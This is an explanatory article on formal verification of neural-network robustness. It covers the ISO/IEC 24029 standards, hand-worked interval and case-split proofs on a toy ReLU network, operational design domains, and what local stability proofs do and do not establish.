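# Formal robustness properties for neural networks: how standards and verification tools specify them, and what a proof entitles an assessor to claim

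## Neural networks, formal proof and the ISO/IEC 24029 series

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which developers obtain by training the program on examples rather than by writing rules. Neural networks label photographs, transcribe speech and steer vehicles. In some of them, a change to the input that a person would hardly notice can change the output completely. Such a network lacks robustness, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances.

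Nobody can check "whatever the circumstances" directly, so engineers check narrower claims. They can run the network on altered data and count the errors (a statistical method), or try it out in the field and ask experts to judge it (an empirical method). They can also use formal methods, which attempt to prove mathematically that the network behaves as required for every input in a stated set. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) devoted a separate standard to formal methods, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), Part 2 of their 24029 series. It covers four kinds of property: whether the output stays the same (stability), how much it changes (sensitivity), which inputs influence it (relevance) and which states a system controlled by the network can enter (reachability).

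### The network as a function

To prove anything about a neural network, one has to write it as a function. Its input is a list of numbers, such as three brightness values for each pixel of a colour photograph. For a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, the list might contain distances, angles and speeds. The network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds the products and a constant, applies a non-linear function to the sum, and passes the result on. The non-linear function is often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Once training has fixed the weights, the same input always gives the same output, at least mathematically.

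A classifier is a network that outputs one score for each class, together with a rule that picks the class with the highest score as the label. ISO/IEC describe the scores as probabilities, but this does not change the label, because the usual conversion from scores to probabilities preserves their order.

Real networks can have billions of weights. The following one has two inputs and two ReLUs, and a reader can work it by hand:

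y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 0.1

The label is class A if y is above 0 and class B otherwise. This is the same as choosing the class with the highest score, where A scores y, B always scores 0, and ties go to B. The reference input is (0.6, 0.2). For this input, x₁ − x₂ is 0.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0. So y = 0.4 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.3, and the label is A.

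A claim of robustness around the reference input needs a measure of the distance from it to other inputs. Two common measures are the L∞ distance, which is the largest change in any single number, and the L2 or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Between (0.6, 0.2) and (0.44, 0.36), each number changes by 0.16, so the L∞ distance is 0.16 and the L2 distance is about 0.226. The inputs within a chosen radius ε of the reference input form a perturbation set. With two numbers per input, as here, the set is a square with sides of 2ε under L∞ and a disc under L2.

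### Why testing leaves the question open

Suppose a developer claims that the example network answers A for every input within an L∞ radius of 0.16 around the reference input. She tests a hundred inputs drawn at random from that square, and all hundred come out as A. The claim is false all the same. At the corner (0.44, 0.36) the formula gives y = 0.08 − 0 − 0.1 = −0.02, which means B. The failing inputs fill a small triangle at that corner, 1/512 of the square's area, and a hundred random tests miss it altogether about 82% of the time. A thousand tests still miss it about 14% of the time. (With a Euclidean radius of 0.16 the claim would have been true, since the nearest failing input lies about 0.21 away. The number alone, without the distance, says little.)

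Testing looks more practical on a network with two inputs than it is on larger networks. ISO/IEC put the number of possible 8-bit colour images with n pixels at no more than 256 to the power 3n. For a thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels, that number has about 7,400 digits. Even if each brightness value may move by only one step up or down, the perturbation set of a single thumbnail can hold 3 to the power 3,072 images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. In their original proposal for Part 2, ISO/IEC described testing every input as ideal but intractable. They were also concerned that a network's performance on some inputs need not represent its performance on others.

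The output of a ReLU network changes continuously with its input, so tests on a fine enough grid can rule out failures between the grid points, but only if the assessor already knows how fast the output can change there. A limit on that rate is a statement about every input, and establishing it takes a proof.

### From a question to a verdict

ISO/IEC divide formal verification into three steps. The engineer first writes a model that precisely captures all possible behaviours of the system, then states the requirement in mathematical terms, and finally applies a formal method to check whether the model meets the requirement. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. Researchers call the program that carries out the last step a verifier, and label these outcomes proved, violated and unknown.

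For the example network, the model is the formula for y. The requirement must be written down explicitly, for example that y is above 0 for every x₁ between 0.6 − ε and 0.6 + ε and every x₂ between 0.2 − ε and 0.2 + ε. Formal methods need a detailed specification of the expected response in advance, whereas some statistical methods leave it implicit in the test data, according to a note in the draft of Part 3 of the series, which covers statistical methods (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, 2025).

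A verifier computes with whole ranges of inputs instead of trying them one at a time. When ε is 0.1, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.2 and x₁ + x₂ − 1 is at most 0. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is therefore at least 0.2 and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is exactly 0, which proves that y is at least 0.1 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

At ε = 0.13 the same arithmetic is inconclusive. It gives at least 0.14 for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and at most 0.06 for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), so it guarantees only that y is at least 0.14 − 0.06 − 0.1 = −0.02. This negative bound is not a counterexample, because no single input produces both extremes, which would require x₁ to be at its smallest for one and at its largest for the other.

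A more precise method splits the problem into cases. Where x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the subtracted ReLU is 0 and y equals x₁ − x₂ − 0.1, which is at least 0.04. Where x₁ + x₂ is above 1, y equals 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.24 because x₂ never exceeds 0.33. In both cases y is above 0, so the requirement holds. At ε = 0.16, the same case split finds a counterexample at the corner (0.44, 0.36).

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false property as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always proves or disproves the property. Arithmetic with ranges is sound but incomplete, as its failure at 0.13 shows. Case splitting is both sound and complete, but takes longer to run. An unknown verdict therefore neither proves nor disproves the claim about the network. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 uses the terms a little more loosely. It describes formal methods as possibly incomplete,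 meaning unable to check all properties, and certain statistical methods as unsound but able to explore the entire input space and supply counterexamples. "Explore" can only mean that samples may come from anywhere in the space, since no practical number of samples exhausts it.

*A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) treats formal verification as a source of lower bounds on robustness and adversarial testing, the deliberate search for inputs that fool the network, as a source of upper bounds. The example network has a proof of robustness at radius 0.13 and a known failure at 0.16, so only the radii in between remain in doubt.

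### The families of formal methods

Clause 6.2 of Part 2 has entries for solvers, abstract interpretation, reachability analysis and model checking. These methods differ in which properties they can prove or disprove and in how much computation they need.

A solver searches the perturbation set for an input that breaks the requirement. Such an input is a counterexample; if the solver proves that none exists, the requirement holds. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers handle mixtures of logic and arithmetic, while mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives each ReLU an on/off variable and treats the question as an optimisation problem. Both automate the case split above. This is difficult because the number of cases can reach 2ⁿ for n ReLUs, which is about a thousand for ten ReLUs and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. Practical solvers rule out many cases without checking each one, but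 they are not guaranteed to rule out enough to make the problem tractable.

Abstract interpretation generalises the arithmetic with ranges. The verifier replaces the exact set of values at each layer with a simpler shape that is sure to contain it, such as a box, and carries that shape forward to the output. If every point in the final shape meets the requirement, the property is proved. The simplification makes verification faster but less precise, which is why some verdicts are unknown. ISO/IEC mention its use for proving local robustness (robustness around one sample input) in recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep an internal state.

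Reachability analysis concerns a network inside a closed loop, where the network's output affects its environment and therefore its next input. The analyst has to model the environment as well as the network. Starting from a set of initial states, the analysis calculates which states the system could be in after each step and checks whether any of them is a state to avoid. If the environment involves chance, the result is the probability of reaching such a state.

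Model checking systematically explores the states that a model of a system can enter. The number of states explodes as the system grows, and much of Křena and Vojnar's overview, *Automated Formal Analysis and Verification* (2012), covers techniques for coping with this. For recurrent networks, ISO/IEC describe training a finite "shadow model" that approximates the network, then checking the shadow model instead. A proof about the shadow model carries over to the network only if somebody has also bounded the difference between the two. Part 2's published definition of model checking, "formal expression of a theory", looks like an editing slip, because the 2022 draft gave those words as the definition of "model".

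ISO/IEC state that these methods apply to all types of neural network but can have trouble with scale. The claim is hardest to sustain for transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. ISO/IEC identify self-attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs the parts of its input against one another, as the hardest part to verify. They also wrote in 2023 that most current networks were piecewise linear, meaning built from functions like ReLU whose graphs consist of straight pieces. Self-attention is not piecewise linear, so splitting the network into a finite number of linear cases no longer gives an exact answer.

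### The three parts and what they require

Part 1, published in March 2021, is a Technical Report that surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. ISO describes such reports as "entirely informative in nature" in the foreword to its *Guidelines for the selection of statistical methods in standardization and specification*, so Part 1 contains no requirements.

Part 2 is a full International Standard, first published in August 2023 after national bodies voted on the draft between July and October 2022. The ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, SC 42, prepared it with CEN/CLC/JTC 21, the AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, under the Vienna Agreement on cooperation between ISO and CEN.

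Part 3 is newer and still a draft. ISO/IEC registered the project in August 2023, and the draft International Standard is dated 8 December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, the latest recorded stage. According to ISO (2026), a draft at this stage needs approval from at least 75% of the voting member bodies, followed by a confirmation vote on a final draft. Its wording may therefore still change, and it cannot yet be cited as an International Standard.

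In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Part 2 uses all three. A stability criterion *shall* define at least the expected property and the input and output spaces on which the developer measured the criterion. The robustness specification *should* bound the attributes that describe a domain. A developer *may* use a stability criterion to compare models. In the introduction to the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC announced "recommendations and requirements". They removed that sentence before publication but kept the requirements.

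The requirements govern how a developer states and checks a claim. Clause 5, which sets out the four properties and their criteria, contains no minimum radius and no limit on how far an output may vary. ISO/IEC require a sensitivity criterion to name its thresholds but leave the numbers to whoever writes it. The only concrete figure for a perturbation is in an illustration, where a rotation of up to 5 degrees should leave a car classified as a car. The draft of Part 3 is stricter about procedure. ISO/IEC require the threshold to be fixed before the assessment and to suit the task, domain and use case, but the organisation applying it still chooses the number. Two developers could therefore both follow Part 2, one with a proof for rotations of 5 degrees and the other for half a degree. ISO/IEC require an accurate comparison of their networks to use the same task, domain and objective of proof.

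## The domain over which a robustness claim holds

Before two developers can compare their proofs under Part 2, they have to agree on the domain, the set of inputs for which each proof holds. ISO/IEC define it as a "set of possible inputs to a neural network characterized by attributes of the environment". These attributes include the weather, the camera angle and the length of a sentence. A verifier works only with lists of numbers, so someone has to translate the attributes into numbers. This takes a few minutes for some networks, but nobody has a general method for networks that read camera images.

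### Attributes and bounds

An attribute can be any characteristic of an object that a person or a machine can distinguish, quantitatively or qualitatively. Examples include brightness, size, the words in a sentence and the edges of a graph. ISO/IEC require ("shall") that clearly defined attributes determine the domain. They only recommend ("should") that the robustness specification set bounds on those attributes, that the description of the domain be sufficient for the system's task, and that the training data represent the data expected in use.

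ISO/IEC explain in parentheses that a "clearly defined" domain contains bounded objects, meaning objects that can be represented by a finite number of attributes. This definition is too weak for an assessor, who needs a rule that decides which inputs are in the domain. For example, "foggy" is a single attribute, but two engineers can disagree about whether the same photograph is foggy.

ISO/IEC use "bounded domain" to mean a set with a finite number of members. The term can mislead mathematicians, who call a set of numbers bounded if it fits between two limits. The interval from 0 to 1 is bounded in the mathematical sense but not in the ISO/IEC sense, because it contains infinitely many real numbers. The machine numbers in that interval do form a bounded domain, with 1,065,353,217 members in the common 32-bit floating-point format, counting both ends. A proof for all real inputs in the interval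 also covers these machine inputs, but rounding inside the running program is a separate problem.

ISO/IEC gives all valid English sentences as an example of an unbounded domain, and maximum sentence length as an example of an attribute. Bounding the attributes can make the whole domain finite. If a developer limits sentence length, a finite vocabulary yields only finitely many sentences.

### Five sets that people confuse

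People making claims about robustness often confuse the conditions in which a system works, the inputs it should handle and the inputs somebody has checked. The table separates these for an imagined network that reads speed-limit signs from small colour images.

| Set | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions in the world | Motorways in daylight, with less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour |
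| Domain of use | Inputs the network should handle | Every image of a sign that the camera could take in those conditions |
| Input format | Every input the program accepts | All 8-bit colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, including pure static |
| Perturbation set | Altered versions of one sample | One photograph, with each brightness value moved by at most two steps |
| Data distribution | Inputs together with their frequencies | Signs as often as the test cars met them, mostly in dry weather |

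The operational design domain (ODD) comes from road-vehicle engineering. SAE International (2021) defines it in the J3016 taxonomy as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system is specifically designed to function. One example is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, by day, at up to 25 miles an hour. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, and has marked it for revision.

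Engineers use ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), to specify an operational design domain (ODD) in detail. The standard divides an ODD into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements such as traffic, and it requires an objective measurement for every attribute. If a system can handle only light rain, for example, its ODD should state the limit of 2.5 mm an hour. Attributes can depend on one another, as when a vehicle is allowed to drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only at 40 km/h in rain. They can also involve time, with limits such as "up to two minutes of heavy rain". A single image doesn't show how long it has been raining, so the network's current input doesn't always determine whether a vehicle is inside its ODD.

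The ODD also differs from the conditions the vehicle will actually meet, which ISO calls the target operational domain. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence in that domain. According to *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024), the possible traffic situations are endless, and the operational domain can change over time.

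At the other extreme, the set of all inputs that the format allows is too large to be a sensible domain. Most of the images that the sign reader accepts are random noise, for which there is no correct speed limit. When ISO/IEC write that global properties hold over all possible inputs, "possible" has to mean possible within the domain of use. Otherwise, few classifiers could have a global property worth proving.

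The difference between a domain and a distribution matters most when conditions change. In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describe a speech recogniser intended for German as spoken in Germany, by equal numbers of men and women. If 80% of the speakers are men, the average error rate can change, because it depends on how often each kind of input occurs. A proof that holds for every recording in the domain is unaffected. ISO/IEC nevertheless list this case under out-of-distribution robustness, although each recording is in the domain. Recordings of Austrian German lie outside the intended domain, so a proof about the domain implies nothing about them. Rare German words and background noise are atypical but in-domain, so the proof has to cover them.

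Many developers never write the domain down. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) observe that assumptions about where an AI system may be used are implicit in its test data, and that operational data can differ considerably from development data. They conclude that assurance should itself become data-based, with checks during operation that compare operational data with development data. That may well be right for the system as a whole, but formal verification requires an explicit set of inputs, which a folder of test images does not define.

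### From fog to pixel values

For some networks, the developer does not need to make this translation. ISO/IEC give the example of air traffic collision avoidance, where each input has a physical meaning and the domain can be specified as a range of valid values for each input. (The section on reachability discusses ACAS Xu, a much-studied system of this kind.) The ranges may include combinations of values that never occur in flight. A proof remains valid, because a property that holds for every combination in the ranges also holds for those that do occur, but a counterexample may be a combination that never occurs.

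Suppose that the example network's inputs, x₁ and x₂, are sensor readings and that the declared domain is 0.5 to 0.7 for x₁ and 0.1 to 0.3 for x₂. The proof in the previous section that y is at least 0.1 on this box then covers the entire domain, and the reference input in the middle has no special role.

With pixels, the ranges no longer correspond to anything an engineer can name. A brightness of 0.2 at one pixel reveals nothing about fog. The nearest thing to a translation is an optical model. For daylight fog of even density, the standard one mixes the brightness J that a surface would have in clear air with the brightness A of the fog:

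I = J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd))

Here I is the brightness the camera records, d is the distance to the surface in metres, and β is the density of the fog. As an example, consider a dark surface with J = 0.2 in fog with A = 0.8, where the density ranges from 0 to 0.03 per metre. The highest density corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres. As the fog thickens from zero to that density, the recorded brightness rises from 0.2 to 0.36 if the surface is 10 metres away, and from 0.2 to 0.67 if it is 50 metres away.

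For this scene, the foggy images form a curve in the space of all images, because the single number β fixes every pixel at once. If the verifier accepts only a range for each pixel, the ranges are 0.2 to 0.36 for the near surface and 0.2 to 0.67 for the far one. The box defined by these ranges includes an image with a pale near surface and a dark far one, which fog cannot produce. A proof over the box also holds for the foggy images, but a failure might involve only images that fog cannot produce.

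All of this describes a single photograph and requires the distance to every surface in the scene, which an ordinary photograph does not record. Patchy fog, headlights and droplets on the lens would each need another formula. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), simple equations often cannot capture shifts such as a change in the weather.

A half-profile face is harder to specify. The frontal view does not show all of the side of the head, so no formula can turn a frontal photograph into a half-profile. ISO/IEC's example of a domain for face capture consists of faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. Once the face has been located, an engineer can measure its size, but the percentage depends on parts of the face that are not in the image. A program that recognised half-profiles from pixels would itself have to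 analyse faces, and would quite possibly be another neural network with its own errors. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that specifying correct behaviour by hand on the input space is no easier than programming a solution to the original task.

Going from images to conditions is easier. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses vision-language models, which process images and text together, to describe driving scenes with attributes from ISO 34503. Such a description could help determine whether a photograph falls within an ODD, but it does not define a set of images for a verifier to check.

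ISO/IEC acknowledge the gap when they write that developers can verify robustness to environmental change "by using relevant proxy specifications". The proof then covers only the proxy. In their medical example, the patient's orientation can change slightly between two scans. Rotating the image by a few degrees imitates a patient who lies at a slight angle on the table, but not one who has rolled to the side, since that would bring different tissue into view. A verifier cannot establish whether a proxy is relevant, because that is an empirical question.

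Researchers have built closer proxies for the world than a box of pixel values. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a tool, NNLander-VeriF, that derives image constraints from a continuous range of camera positions, though only through simple transformations. *Generate and Verify* (2020) puts a second network, a decoder, in front of the one under assessment. The decoder generates an image from a few scene settings, so an interval of settings represents an infinite set of images. When a proof fails, the verifier generally returns a setting whose image the developer can inspect.

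However, the proof covers only the images that the decoder can generate. If the decoder has not learned to generate glare, the domain excludes images with glare, and the verifier does not flag the omission. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges the same limitation for its own learned models, where the guarantee can only be as good as the model in the specification.

### Do many local proofs cover a domain?

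Most verification research avoids the translation. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) states that the set of reasonable inputs to a recogniser of handwritten digits is too difficult to define, and instead uses a box around each test image, assuming that inputs close to real ones are also reasonable. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) attributes this approach to nearly all existing work. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes the usual stand-in for the set of realistic inputs as a union of small regions around the training data. A developer with thousands of such proofs may be tempted to claim that together they cover the domain.

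The boxes around test images cover almost none of the input space by volume. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 10,000 test images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each image is 784 numbers between 0 and 1. A box with a half-width of 0.1 spans a fifth of the range in each dimension and therefore fills at most 0.2 to the power 784 of the unit cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. All 10,000 boxes together fill at most about 10⁻⁵⁴⁴. The fraction is this small because there are so many dimensions. In the example network, which has only two, 25 boxes of the same size would tile the whole input square.

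This calculation rules out the claim that the proofs cover the input format, but it doesn't settle whether they cover the domain of use. Nearly every point in the cube is static, which nobody claims a digit recogniser should handle. Volume is also a strange measure in so many dimensions, since a box that spans 99.9% of every pixel's range still misses more than half of the cube. If realistic digits occupy a small enough part of the space, 10,000 boxes might cover all of them.

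A robustness claim has to hold for new images, but Geng and colleagues report that neighbourhoods of the MNIST training images cover 0% of the test images. In their example, a test image of a 1 is more than 0.2 in L∞ distance from its nearest training image, but the network classifies an altered version of that training image, at distance 0.2, as an 8. No correct proof around the training image can therefore reach the test image. This evidence is much stronger than the argument from volume because it concerns real digits, but it depends on the choice of L∞, which measures only the largest change in any one pixel. Moving a pen stroke sideways by one pixel changes some pixels along its edge from black to white, so two nearly identical digits can be at a distance of almost 1.

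Geng and colleagues propose defining regions by which units in the network are active. A neural activation pattern lists the units that must be active and those that must be inactive, based on what most training images of a digit have in common. The verifier then tries to prove that the network gives that digit's label to every input with the pattern. One pattern they verified covered up to 84% of the test images.

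Defining the region by a pattern brings a real gain, but makes the region's meaning somewhat less clear. The pattern describes the network's reaction, whereas ISO/IEC characterise a domain by attributes of the environment, and the developer must run the network on an image to learn whether it belongs to the region. The patterns also separate the digits imperfectly. At the most inclusive setting, 967 of the 980 test images of a zero have the zero pattern, and so do 20 images of other digits. A stricter setting reduces those 20 to one, but keeps only 775 of the zeros.

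The share of fresh inputs that fall within proved regions is still a far better measure than volume. *AutoSpec* (2024) uses a similar idea. It scores sets of specifications by their precision and recall on held-out data, and notes that a specification with an infinite output range is worthless because every network satisfies it. If a developer draws 3,000 fresh inputs independently from one source and all of them lie in proved regions, she can claim with 95% confidence that less than 0.1% of inputs from that source lie outside them. The restriction to that source is serious, and if fog occurs in only one of its images in 5,000, the sample may well contain none.

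### Covering every realistic input

Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, give an example of a complete coverage argument. They model an idealised road with a centreline and two side lines. A camera at a fixed height can move about two metres to either side of the centreline and turn by up to 60 degrees either way. The network estimates the camera's offset and angle from a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image.

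Yang and Rinard define the domain by the camera's position and derive the pixel values from it. They divide the ranges of camera offset and angle into tiles. For each tile, they use a formula that traces a ray from each pixel to the scene to compute a box containing every image the camera could take from there. A solver bounds the network's output over that box, and they compare these bounds with the range of true answers in the tile. For example, if the true offset lies between 10 and 10.2 and the output between 9.9 and 10.5, the error is at most 0.5. The largest of these error bounds across all tiles applies to every image the camera can take in the modelled world.

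This also settles the dispute about volume. Two numbers determine each image, so the possible images form a surface with no volume in a 1,024-dimensional space. Cutting each number's range into 100 pieces would give 10,000 tiles, as many as there were boxes around the MNIST test images, and together the tiles would cover every possible image. The number of tiles depends on the number of attributes, not the number of pixels, but it grows exponentially. Ten attributes cut into 100 pieces each would need 10²⁰ tiles.

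The tiles also supply the correct answer. A local proof around a labelled photograph shows that the label stays the same nearby but, as Yang and Rinard point out, not that it is still correct.

Yang and Rinard's guarantee is sound if the tiles include every state of the world under consideration, each box contains every image observable from its tile, and the bounds on the true answers and on the network's outputs are valid. For their idealised road, all of these conditions can be established mathematically. For a real road, two of them depend on facts about the world. The tiles must include every state in the ODD, and the camera model must allow for every image the real camera can produce, including the effects of noise, dirt and an ageing lens. A model that allows for too many images keeps the guarantee sound but may cause the proof to fail. Their road has fixed brightness values and no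 weather, shadows or other vehicles, so the guarantee does not extend to a photograph of an actual road.

Evidence for the two premises can also go out of date. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 would require developers to keep collecting representative data after deployment and to check the network's robustness against the original thresholds. The stated goal is to verify that the system's current domain of use is still compatible with the domain on which its developers validated it.

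## Stability: when the output must stay the same

Once a developer has fixed the domain, she must state what the network has to do on it. The simplest requirement is that the output stay the same. ISO/IEC call this stability, which entry 3.5 of Part 2 defines as the "extent to which the output of a neural network remains the same" when its inputs change. They add in a note that a more stable network is less likely to change its output when the input changes are noise.

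A verifier can't use this wording as it stands, because "extent" suggests a quantity and "less likely" a probability, while a proof gives a yes-or-no answer. A verifier also can't tell noise from information. For example, a short stroke that turns a 1 into a 7 changes few pixels but isn't noise. The wording in the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3, "invariant output under specified perturbations", is closer to a formula, but someone still has to specify the perturbations.

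### Property and criterion

In subclause 5.3, ISO/IEC distinguish the stability property, which is the expected behaviour, from the stability criterion, which is used to check whether the property holds on a given domain. A developer can express the property as a closed-end question ("is the variation under this threshold?") or an open-ended one ("what is the largest stable domain?").

The criterion has to cover the whole domain and not just a set of examples, such as the training or validation data. For the example network, the required input space, output space and property could be:

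- Inputs: all real x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.
- Outputs: the labels A and B.
- Property: the label is A throughout.

Stability depends on the choice of output space. On this box the label never changes, but y ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, so the network is perfectly stable in its label but much less so in y.

ISO/IEC say that a developer who wants to prove that a network copes with noisy inputs "shall" express a stability property. She "should" use stability where the expected behaviour has some regularity, and "should not" use it on a chaotic system, in which small differences grow quickly. If they double at every step, two starting points one millionth apart are about one unit apart after twenty steps. Correct forecasts for neighbouring inputs then differ greatly, so a stable network would be wrong. ISO/IEC still allow developers to compare networks by their stability on such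 systems, but the network that reacts less to input changes may well be the worse forecaster.

### Local robustness as a formula

For a classifier, stability over a domain D means that every input receives the same class c:

for every x in D, class(f(x)) = c

For a regression network, which outputs a quantity, it means that every output stays within a tolerance δ of a reference value r:

for every x in D, |f(x) − r| ≤ δ

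Researchers usually take D to be the perturbation set around one sample x₀, and c to be the label that the network itself gives to x₀. The result is local robustness, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, define in essentially this way (though they call the radius δ):

for every x, if ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

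This formula does not restrict x to the domain of use. According to *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023), tools built on automated reasoning assume unconstrained inputs. If the example network's sensors report only values from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 around (0.6, 0.2) includes the impossible reading x₂ = −0.05.

A verifier can decide the question by computing how close the strongest rival class could come, or how far ahead it could get, anywhere in the perturbation set. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls this the worst-case margin. In the example network, class B always scores 0, so this margin depends only on how low y can go.

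Within an L∞ radius ε of (0.6, 0.2), the difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at the corner (0.6 − ε, 0.2 + ε), where it equals 0.4 − 2ε. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 0.8 there, so the subtracted ReLU is 0 and y = 0.3 − 2ε. Where the sum exceeds 1, y equals 0.9 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.5 − 2ε. The minimum of y is therefore exactly 0.3 − 2ε for every ε up to 0.2, and the label is A throughout the region if ε is below 0.15.

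Interval arithmetic gives the same bound up to ε = 0.1. Beyond that, it combines extreme values that cannot occur together, as it did at 0.13, and the bound becomes 0.5 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.125.

| ε | Exact minimum of y | Interval bound on y | Exact verdict | Interval verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | proved | proved |
| 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 | proved | proved |
| 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.06 | proved | unknown |
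| 0.15 | 0 | −0.10 | violated | unknown |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | −0.30 | violated | unknown |

At 0.15 the corner (0.45, 0.35) gives a tie, which goes to B. At 0.2 the counterexample is (0.4, 0.4), with y = −0.1.

Splitting the box in two resolves the unknown verdict at 0.14. For x₁ between 0.46 and 0.6, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.94, so interval arithmetic shows that y is at least 0.12 − 0 − 0.1 = 0.02. For x₁ between 0.6 and 0.74, it shows that y is at least 0.26 − 0.08 − 0.1 = 0.08. Both bounds are positive, so the property holds on the whole box.

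### The largest stable domain

Within the square where both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the largest stable domain around the reference input is the whole region that the network labels A. It contains the inputs with x₂ below 0.45 and x₁ more than 0.1 above x₂, and covers about 30% of the square. Nobody can describe such a region for a network with thousands of inputs, so practitioners fix a shape and a centre and search for the maximal radius, the limit below which local robustness holds. In the example, this radius is 0.15, and the corresponding box covers 9% of the square.

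Katz and colleagues point out that a solver that decides whether the property holds at a given radius can also find the maximal radius by binary search, because a property that holds at one radius holds at every smaller one. In a search between 0 and 0.2, a complete verifier proves the property at 0.1, finds a violation at 0.15, and then proves the property at 0.125 and 0.1375. These four queries show that the maximal radius is between 0.1375 and 0.15. With interval arithmetic, the search would instead converge to 0.125, which is only a lower bound on the maximal radius.

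This affects how developers compare networks. The example network meets ISO/IEC's conditions for comparison (the same task, domain and objective of proof) when compared with itself, but one verifier would certify a radius of 0.125 and another 0.15. An accurate comparison also requires using the same verifier for both networks, or a complete verifier.

A stability query can be slow when the output change it tests is close to the true maximum. Katz and colleagues examined five inputs of a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLUs. With the input radius fixed at 0.018, they asked whether any class's score could change by as much as 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03. The solver proved three of the inputs stable at 0.01 and all five at 0.03. For one input, it found a counterexample at 0.01 in five seconds. Finding one at 0.02 took about two hours, and the proof at 0.03 took more than ten hours on a single machine.

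### Stable but wrong

A network that answers A to every input is perfectly stable, even when A is wrong. ISO/IEC therefore state that a stability criterion relies on existing information about the expected output, which the developer may already know or may obtain from a simulation or a solver. ISO/IEC wrote in the 2022 draft that checking stability shows whether the performance "will hold too", but rightly changed "will" to "can" in the published text.

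The formula for local robustness uses the network's own label for x₀, so it doesn't depend on the correct label. If the correct label for (0.6, 0.2) is B, the network is wrong at that input, and the proof at radius 0.14 shows that it gives the same wrong answer to every input within that radius.

A stability proof can guarantee errors even when the label at the centre is correct. Suppose the true class is A only where x₁ is at least 0.5. The box of radius 0.14 extends down to x₁ = 0.46, so a proof that the output stays A throughout the box guarantees errors on a seventh of it. A larger proved radius would mean a larger region of errors. ISO/IEC describe the criterion as well suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar. That condition has to guide the choice of ε, which a later section covers.

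In subclause 5.1 of the 2022 draft, ISO/IEC wrote that variations such as weather and lighting are typically not expected to change the network's "output". The published text has "robustness" instead. The draft sentence is nearly a stability property, but it is too strong, since a network that recommends a driving speed should change its output in heavy rain. The published sentence avoids this mistake but is less precise, because nobody can check whether robustness has changed without first stating which outputs are acceptable.

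### Why no useful classifier is stable everywhere

Local proofs leave other inputs open, so it is tempting to demand the same behaviour everywhere:

for every x and x′ in D, if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then class(f(x)) = class(f(x′))

No classifier can satisfy this property on a connected domain (one in a single piece) if it assigns more than one label there. On a path from an input labelled A to an input labelled B, taken in steps shorter than ε, the label must change at some step, and the two ends of that step form a counterexample. In the example network, (0.301, 0.2) is labelled A and (0.299, 0.2) is labelled B. The argument doesn't require the network to be continuous. It also applies to the finite set of all 8-bit images if ε allows a change of one brightness level, because a series of such changes can turn any image into any other. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural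 Networks*, conclude that only a degenerate model could be locally robust at every point.

The argument does not apply to a domain with gaps. Suppose the example network will only receive inputs from two boxes, one with x₁ from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3, the other with these ranges swapped. The network labels every input in one box as A and every input in the other as B, and the boxes are 0.2 apart, so the formula holds for every ε below 0.2. Real photographs of cats and trucks may be separated in the same way, but a verifier would need a formal description of the realistic images, which developers generally lack.

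### What the repairs give up

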